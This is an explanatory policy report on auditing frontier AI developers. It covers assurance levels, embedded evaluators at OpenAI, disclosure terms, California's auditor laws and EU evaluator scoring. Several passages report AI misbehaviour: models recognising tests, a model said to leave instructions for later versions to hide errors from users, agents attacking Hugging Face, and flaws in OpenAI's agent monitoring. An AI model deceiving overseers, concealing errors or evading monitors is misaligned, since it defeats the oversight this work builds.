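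The proposal that accompanied the launch defines frontier AI auditing as two tasks. Outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to information that isn't public. The proposal includes the second task because a company could easily pass verification by making only vague claims, such as that it had "thought about safety".

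The proposal would cover developers whose systems are at most a year behind the best on general benchmarks, whatever their training compute. The risks it covers include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The American state laws cover much less.

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to assess the company as a whole, because findings about one product may not hold for the rest of the company. Tarn's public chatbot may have excellent filters while a preview version for business partners has none. Tarn might also loosen a filter a week after the audit. The chatbot might refuse a dangerous request but answer five harmless-looking parts of it in separate conversations. Thieves who stole the model's weights could run it without any filters. At least two frontier developers have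 lost research secrets to theft, though not necessarily weights.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions. They would check the hardware partly because a large undisclosed training run would show up in the company's use of chips. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss this shift from auditing models to auditing organisations in an interview for the website Lawfare.

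But a whole company is much harder to assess than a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less certain as evaluators move from a model to a system and then to several agents working together. Brundage and Reuel can both be right, since an audit of the whole company addresses the more important question but gives a less precise answer.

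### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AAL measures how confident the auditor can be, so a high level does not mean that the company did well. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. AALs are also broader than the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
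| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Practice may differ from the documents; other systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and compute | Reruns of some internal tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | Anything outside the samples; hidden systems; skilled fraud |
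| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, compute accounting | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus inspections of buildings at short notice | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several separately chosen teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Unknown ways to cheat; undiscovered flaws in cryptography |

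Compute accounting means comparing how much computing power a company has with how the company says it used that power. Brundage and his co-authors consider the cost estimates very uncertain.

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors look mainly for honest mistakes and carelessness, but from AAL-3 they also have to consider that the company may be lying to them. AAL-4 extends to what its proposers call "treaty-grade" verification, which the United States and China might need if they agreed on common safety rules but didn't trust each other to keep them.

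The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. The proposal doesn't settle who should need AAL-3 or AAL-4, but it calls for the leading companies to start trials of both.

Auditing practice fell well short of this when Brundage and his co-authors wrote their proposal. The Decoder reports that AAL-1 roughly matches what happens today, but that seems too generous, because most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers and the proposal counts only a few recent assessments as AAL-1. One was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR could read some of the passages redacted from the public version, so it could tell the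 public whether those redactions were reasonable. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts and tested a model only once. Brundage and his co-authors knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

The annual audit in Illinois doesn't match any level on the scale, because it gives the auditor internal records much like those at AAL-2 but no express right to the model access that even AAL-1 assumes.

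### One claim at four levels

At **AAL-1**, Tarn's auditor has three weeks. The auditor first checks that the model can solve the laboratory problems with the filters off, because if it can't, failed attacks would not be evidence that the filters work. Then 30 novices and a few experienced attackers try the filtered version, and all of them fail. The auditor reads an overview of the safeguards, interviews the person in charge, and reports finding no novice who got help.

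If Tarn is careless, an older app may still run the same model without the new filters, and nobody will have looked at it. If Tarn is dishonest, it can put stricter filters on the auditor's account than on customers' accounts. Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss deceptive tests like this as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. (A model may also recognise a test without any help from its developer.)

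**AAL-2.** Over several months, the auditor reruns some of Tarn's tests, reads the release checklist and past incident reports, and interviews staff from the safety, security and product teams. This could reveal that Tarn ran five red-teaming exercises and published only the best result. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the model's answers with patterns in the answers customers receive, to confirm that both come from the same model. This comparison would catch a crude substitution, but little research has examined whether it also detects a changed filter, which matters here because Tarn's claim is about its filters.

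Sampling leaves another gap. If three of Tarn's 60 internal tests have false results and the auditor reruns ten chosen at random, the chance of missing all three is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 57%

If Tarn is careless, it could therefore have several bad results that nobody notices. If it is dishonest, it could omit a large customer's unfiltered version from the list of products it gives the auditor.

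At **AAL-3**, the auditors stay for years and can examine any product, including those Tarn uses only internally. If an engineer loosens a filter, an alert goes out automatically, and the earlier audit opinion stops applying until someone reviews the change. If Tarn were careless, it could hide little for long, though it might share a weakness with the whole industry, such as an unknown bug in widely used software.

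Tarn could still cheat by tampering with the monitoring or secretly training a small, unfiltered version. Suppose Tarn uses 2 × 10^26 operations in a year and its records account for 99% of them, which leaves 2 × 10^24 unexplained. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations. The unexplained operations would be enough for more than 8,000 such runs, and a single run might remove the model's refusals.

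**AAL-4.** Auditors check the chips directly, use logs that Tarn cannot alter without leaving traces, and visit data centres at short notice. Separate teams check the same facts, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors might be able to confirm that every copy of the model available to customers runs behind the approved filters. They would catch almost any careless mistake, and a dishonest company could deceive them only by using a method that well-funded experts had not foreseen.

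Even then, the auditors may not know whether Tarn's claim is true. They know that the filters are on and the records are complete, but they still have to judge whether the novices in the test resemble the people who might really attempt this, and whether ten hours is long enough. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues left it unclear whether AI helped novices at all, even though nobody suspected the researchers of hiding data. Moving up the levels mostly gives auditors better reasons to trust the evidence, and helps them much less in judging what it means for the real world.

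### Doubts about the proposal

The Frontier Model Forum describes a much more modest form of outside review. Its report explicitly leaves out auditing and legal compliance. Developers bring in outsiders when they think it useful, decide how deeply to involve them, and give them only the information necessary. For a model far from a danger threshold, the Forum thinks confirming a few selected results may be enough. This approach is cheaper, exposes fewer secrets and concentrates scarce experts on the riskiest models.

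The weakness of this approach is that the company decides how far its own model is from the threshold. Tarn's old virology quiz made its model look very safe, so the model would have seemed to need only a light check. Tarn therefore had no reason to ask an outsider to review the method. The Forum's methods are also better suited to finding mistakes than lies, because reviewers work largely from documents the developer supplies.

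Brundage and his co-authors account for the possibility that a developer will lie, but nobody has tested their proposed safeguards. They estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. Some of the tools had been tried only in small experiments. For instance, researchers had run tests that kept both the model and the questions secret, but not on a full-size commercial model. Since an AAL-3 audit lasts several years, even one that began in early 2027 would not have a full record before about 2029.

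A harder objection is that the science may not support a confident opinion at any level. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the settings in which the testers ran the model. AVERI's supporters can reply that an audit can be useful without predicting the future. For example, an auditor could find out that Tarn hid four bad results without any advance in science.

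That reply works as long as readers know which kind of finding they are reading. The public often believes that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the credit rating agencies that gave risky packages of loans their highest grade before the 2008 crash. Buyers of an AI product may well mistake "AAL-3" on a company's website for a safety rating, and few will read a long list of exclusions.

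## Outside evaluators working inside the company

An AAL-3 audit would keep auditors inside a developer for years. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a close equivalent, in which outside evaluators work at the company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI announced its first four agreements in November. These agreements let evaluators study models that OpenAI is still training, but OpenAI keeps considerable control over whom the evaluators talk to and which evidence they can publish.

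### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model, and their results can become outdated if the company changes the product after the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. The public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the problem was fixed.

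A yearly auditor can read the company's records but usually arrives after the important decisions have been made. Suppose that in February Tarn's half-trained model starts claiming to have passed tests it never ran. The engineers change the rewards it gets in training, see no more false claims and continue training. An evaluator who tests the finished model in May sees nothing wrong, and an auditor who arrives in September finds a note that the engineers fixed the problem. An embedded evaluator could run the February version again, compare it with later ones and ask the engineers how they know that the model stopped making false claims rather than learning to make ones that are harder to detect.

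Something similar has happened in a real training run. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. OpenAI chose to publish this finding, but an outsider with access only to the released model would have had little chance of discovering the behavior.

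Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that tests from outside are useful as a preliminary check, but that evaluators need deeper access to test for behaviour that a model might conceal. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, adds that many risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. It also argues that embedding evaluators is more secure than other ways of giving them deep access. For example, an evaluator who works on the company's own computers doesn't need to take copies of anything away.

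### Six days on site

OpenAI let outside investigators in after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct, and METR published their findings in August. They had two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so its opinions on the company deserve some caution.)

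The investigators received far more material than they could read. Three people each reading one transcript every five minutes, eight hours a day for six days, would read about 1,700 in total. So the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which its report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. He also said researchers lack good methods for understanding what a large group of agents is doing together.

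These limits matter more for findings that something didn't happen than for findings that it did. If an AI reader reports that one agent told another to hide something, a person can open the original message and check. A finding that no agent did so depends on the AI reader recognising any such message, and nobody can check that without reading everything. Running the same reader again won't help if it misunderstands a whole category of messages.

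METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, which would have been very hard to find without the code. OpenAI told them it had since patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, which an evaluator who stayed could have done by repeating the attacks.

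### The pledges of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge the same day. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

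The phrase leaves many details unspecified. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues at their desks, read old messages and stay for years, but cannot publish what they find. GovAI's paper, published nine days after the pledges, divides the problem into seven design questions, including how long an assessment lasts, how evaluators gather information and what they may disclose. It recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. It suggests starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended.

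OpenAI published its own terms the next day. They consist of four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators make them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour in a developer's models. It wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies the same questions.

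### The four agreements

The agreements announced on 16 November are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of each one.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff | Six people for four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
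| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | Intermediate versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
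| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo finds no attempts in OpenAI's internal records but finds that a model could plan one without leaving a trace, the clean records prove very little. Apollo will be able to examine the rewards and written reasoning from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. This will let Apollo look for cases where OpenAI accidentally rewarded a model for deceiving the company.

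METR has the most freedom within its task. It sets its own priorities and can run new experiments to follow up on its findings. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope at the time of OpenAI's announcement.

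Transluce will examine the tests themselves. Of the four assessments, this is the closest to a check on whether Tarn's virology quiz was a good test. OpenAI and Transluce also plan an eight-week follow-on in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It reports mainly to the company it is assessing, though it has promised to publish some of what it learns. According to The Information, as relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

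As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the Illinois auditor's main job, so the evaluators could not replace the auditor. They would work well together, though, because the auditor could check whether OpenAI ran its tests and Transluce could judge whether those tests were worth running.

### How far this is from an employee's access

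Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's descriptions likewise mention conversations with researchers only for Apollo and Transluce. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before a substantive conversation.

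This restriction could easily hide a problem. Suppose five of Tarn's 100 researchers know that the company abandoned an alarming test, and an evaluator may interview ten people. If the evaluator picks them at random, there is a 58% chance that none of the ten knows about the test. If Tarn picks them, it can choose ten who don't know. An evaluator who could read the company's messages might learn about the test without interviewing any of those five researchers.

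Altman's promise therefore remains unfulfilled. Engagements of six weeks and four months fall short of the continuous presence that GovAI recommends, because evaluators cannot see how OpenAI trains its next model once they have left. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask for more interviews. Those are fair points about a pilot, and US law does not require OpenAI to run one.

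### Who controls the published report

Companies and evaluators agree that reports should leave out details that would help criminals. The dispute is about who decides what is too dangerous to publish, and whether readers will know that something is missing. OpenAI's 2026 agreements with evaluators handle these questions in very different ways.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's entire post about the evaluation, which METR disclosed at the top. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, so readers cannot tell whether it was sensitive details or an embarrassing conclusion.

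Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can still weaken a report by having evidence redacted, because "we found three attempts at subversion" is much less convincing without the transcripts, and other researchers cannot check it.

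A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose a Tarn engineer tells an evaluator that the company stopped a test halfway because the results looked bad. Under terms like Apollo's, the evaluator can publish this only if it finds the abandoned test in the records or gets an attestation from Tarn, a formal statement that the claim is true. If Tarn declines to give one, the evaluator may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects Tarn from rumors, but it also means that when an employee says something true and important, the public may learn only that Tarn declined to confirm something.

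Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for telling developers in advance about security vulnerabilities, such as a universal method of getting past a model's refusals, where a technical fix is feasible. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately and aims to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish. The distinction makes sense, since criminals can exploit a published security hole while the company repairs it, but a delay in reporting that a model flatters its users mostly helps the company. The agreement with OpenAI limits Transluce's freedom to publish by barring it from releasing results about models that only OpenAI uses, which the public has no other way to learn about.

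According to a column in the Financial Express, Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The columnist doubts that either company would let evaluators decide what the public is told, and suggests letting companies correct errors and flag dangerous details while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The published version would still contain the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any serious disagreement.

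This is a sensible division of powers, and a time limit would make it stronger. A company that may not edit a report can still delay its publication by taking a year to fix the problem. The EU's Code of Practice already has such a limit for tests after release, normally 30 business days. A similar limit for embedded evaluators would give a company six weeks to repair a flaw, and could allow more time if the repair needs it and the evaluator agrees.

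### Goodwill and independence

The usual argument for outside assessment is that it reduces conflicts of interest, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains. Critics of embedding evaluators inside the company say it brings the conflict back. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism, and one who spends every day with the engineers may start to see problems as they do.

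The November agreements give some support to this objection. METR will assess one training run while the scope of its next assessment is still open, and Transluce will finish its first report before the longer follow-on. OpenAI could narrow or cancel METR's next assessment or Transluce's follow-on without breaking any law, and the evaluators would understand this even if OpenAI never threatened to do so.

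The company's own employees may be more vulnerable. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

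The counterargument is that a fully independent evaluator with no access would have missed the most important evidence. Someone outside OpenAI could not have tested its monitoring code or compared mid-training versions of a model. The evaluators have also been fairly open about their constraints. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post, and Apollo published the limits on its access. They have a commercial and professional reason to be open, since OpenAI also has little use for an evaluator nobody believes.

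But this argument supports giving evaluators inside access, not making them depend on the company for it. American bank supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks, and the banks cannot ask them to leave because of an unwelcome report. The examiners don't have to negotiate for access to files. They may still become too friendly with the bankers, which is a good reason to rotate them. A law could give evaluators of AI companies the same position.

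Until then, Bogen's questions about control are a good way to judge each agreement. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR chooses what to look for in it. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on the models and the questions together, though Apollo decides what to conclude. A finding by METR that a particular behaviour occurred in that run would deserve considerable trust, but none of the four will have seen enough to support a claim that OpenAI's models are safe in general.

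### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI says the November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the accord on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

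Other laws might give such a promise some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It would have to show that the promise was specific and mattered to customers, which is difficult with a phrase like "independent assessments". State law offers a clearer route. If OpenAI wrote into its frontier AI framework that embedded evaluators would examine every large training run, the Attorneys General of California, New York and Illinois could enforce the promise. That also gives a cautious company a reason to leave the promise out.

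A federal statute would be more reliable. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. At a meeting with lawmakers on 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind.

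A law can require an audit without putting anyone inside the company, as the Illinois law does. To put auditors inside, the bill would need to give them a right to see models in training and to talk to staff whom the company had not selected. Trahan and Obernolte were still revising the bill in late November 2026, so its audit provisions may change. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

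## Who may audit, and who chooses and pays them

OpenAI chose the four organisations that now evaluate its models from the inside, and no public body had to approve the choice. California has since passed two laws on who may audit AI companies, and the EU's AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators. These measures should help exclude auditors who are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest. But they all leave the choice of auditor to the company, and an experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that letting companies choose their auditors strongly affects what the auditors report.

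### Registration in California

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, but AB 1405 does not require any company to have one.

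This definition fits compliance audits better than tests of models. If Tarn hires a firm to check whether it followed its frontier AI framework, as SB 53 requires, the firm will have to register. Virologists who test whether Tarn's model can help make a virus could argue that the definition excludes them because they examined the model and not Tarn's controls. A researcher who tests a public model on her own initiative is not covered, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

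Registration mainly requires auditors to disclose information rather than prove their competence. An auditor gives the agency its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

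Registered auditors then have continuing duties:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the company.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a major role at the company in the matter under audit.
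- People working on the audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while it lasts.
- The team must together have the skills the audit needs.
- They must keep their reports and the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

An earlier draft barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version allows an auditor to start negotiating a job with Tarn within days of signing a favourable report.

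The report must give the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, where appropriate ways to fix each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. If Tarn refused to let the auditor use the model, and this left a material gap in the evidence, the report must mention it. But the auditor gives the report only to Tarn. The law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the public may never learn of the gap.

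Licensed accountants must register too, but they automatically meet the rules on independence and report content if they follow their profession's standards. For other auditors, the agency can investigate complaints, remove offenders from the registry after giving them a chance to put things right, and refer cases to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine for auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million.

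### Independent verification organizations

SB 813, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Before designating an IVO, the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

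An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the results. (Illinois has a similar ban.) The agency will write procedures for suspending IVOs, and these procedures must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't require these reports to include findings about particular companies.

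The bill changed a lot in the legislature. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version from the summer in which a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

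The final law requires the agency to convene working groups instead of a commission. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Unlike most officials, the engineers know how the models work. But their employers are the IVOs' future customers, so the companies will have a say in the criteria for their own assessors.

### What an audit is worth in court

A company might volunteer for an audit if it helps in a lawsuit. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a developer with a certificate a "rebuttable presumption" that it had exercised reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). If a hospital had sued Tarn over a cyberattack, the court would have had to assume that Tarn had been careful unless the hospital proved otherwise.

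Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the exact meaning is unclear. The clause applies whether or not the audit's result is good, so the hospital might also use the audit, for instance to show that the auditor warned Tarn in March and Tarn did nothing. A company that expects a bad report may decide it is safer not to commission an audit.

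The weaker clause has the advantage of giving companies less reason to seek a lenient auditor, because a favourable report helps them less in court. A presumption of reasonable care would have made a lenient auditor very valuable to companies before California had any experience of supervising auditors.

### The executive order and the November proposals

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought several deadlines forward. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than before. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the main work on the auditor registry. Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May, but December is more likely, since May is the deadline for the IVO criteria. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, so auditors may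 have about 13 months when they can register but don't have to.

The order also asked for advice on whether frontier companies should have to host an IVO in their laboratories for regular audits. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, another proposal would have companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that an IVO considers adequate. On-site IVOs would resemble the evaluators OpenAI invited, except that a company could not end the arrangement when it disliked the findings.

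The resulting recommendations, published in November, go well beyond SB 813. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes mandatory, continuing oversight by third parties, with the state setting baseline standards. The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning evaluations to them itself, according to CalMatters. IVOs would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois auditors do not have to do this. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them, and members could introduce bills from 7 December.

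Federal lawmakers have also considered licensing. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who sponsor the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal centre would have licensed IVOs, received their audit results and referred suspected violations to the US Attorney General. Large developers would have had to hire an IVO twice a year.

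### Scoring evaluators in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice requires external evaluators to be qualified and independent, but it is hard to say how much expertise or independence is enough. The AI Office therefore wants to score evaluators on both. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October.

To be well qualified, an evaluator needs expertise in the field of the risk, such as virology, and skill in evaluating models. The European Commission treats these as separate requirements. This makes sense because a virologist may not know how to get answers from a model that refuses, and a machine learning expert may not notice an error in the model's answer that would kill the cell culture.

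The AI Office assesses an evaluator's independence by asking whether it is free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. An evaluator might lack managerial independence if one of the provider's executives sat on its board, financial independence if the provider supplied most of its income, and operational independence if it could not work without the provider's computers. Workshop participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

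A score can distinguish between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer and another that gets 80%, while a simple ban on conflicts of interest requires a cutoff somewhere between them. But averaging scores across criteria can hide a lack of independence. If the AI Office gave marks out of ten, an evaluator with ten for qualification and two for independence would average six, the same as an evaluator with six for each, although a highly qualified evaluator under the developer's control is a poor choice. Requiring a minimum mark on each criterion would solve this.

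| | Registration (AB 1405) | Designation (SB 813) | Scoring (AI Office proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for auditors | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | No | No licence; the Code requires signatories to use qualified evaluators |
| Assessed before the work starts | Little beyond the information supplied | Expertise, methods and independence | Expertise, evaluation skills and independence |
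| Main consequence of poor conduct | Removal from the registry | Suspension or loss of IVO status | Probably a lower score |
| Who selects the auditor | The company | The company | The company |

### The conflict of interest in choosing and paying

An auditor whom the company selects has something to lose by writing a harsh report. A soft report also carries a risk, because somebody may find out. In purely financial terms, softening the report pays if

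p × V > q × L

V is the value of the client's future business, and p is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. L is what the auditor would lose if somebody exposed a soft report, and q is the chance of exposure.

Suppose the auditor expects to earn a profit of $200,000 a year from Tarn for five more years, so V is $1 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing Tarn by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. A soft report would cost the auditor $10 million if it were exposed, but the chance of that is only 2%, so its expected cost is $200,000. The auditor can therefore expect to be $300,000 better off with the soft report, even though nobody has bribed or threatened anyone. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but a system of audits should not depend on it.

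Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Banning payments that depend on the result does not remove this pressure, because Tarn can pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire a different auditor the next year.

An auditor can also depend on a developer without receiving fees from it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used this access to run the AI agents that read most of the evidence. The agents' model came from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR's critical findings suggest that the free access did not make its report more favorable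 to OpenAI. But without it, METR would have needed another $400,000 or a different way to read the evidence, so OpenAI could have made the investigation much shallower by declining to help.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from environmental audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative.

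They divided 473 plants at random. The control group kept the old system, while 233 plants had audits under new rules:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was drawn at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

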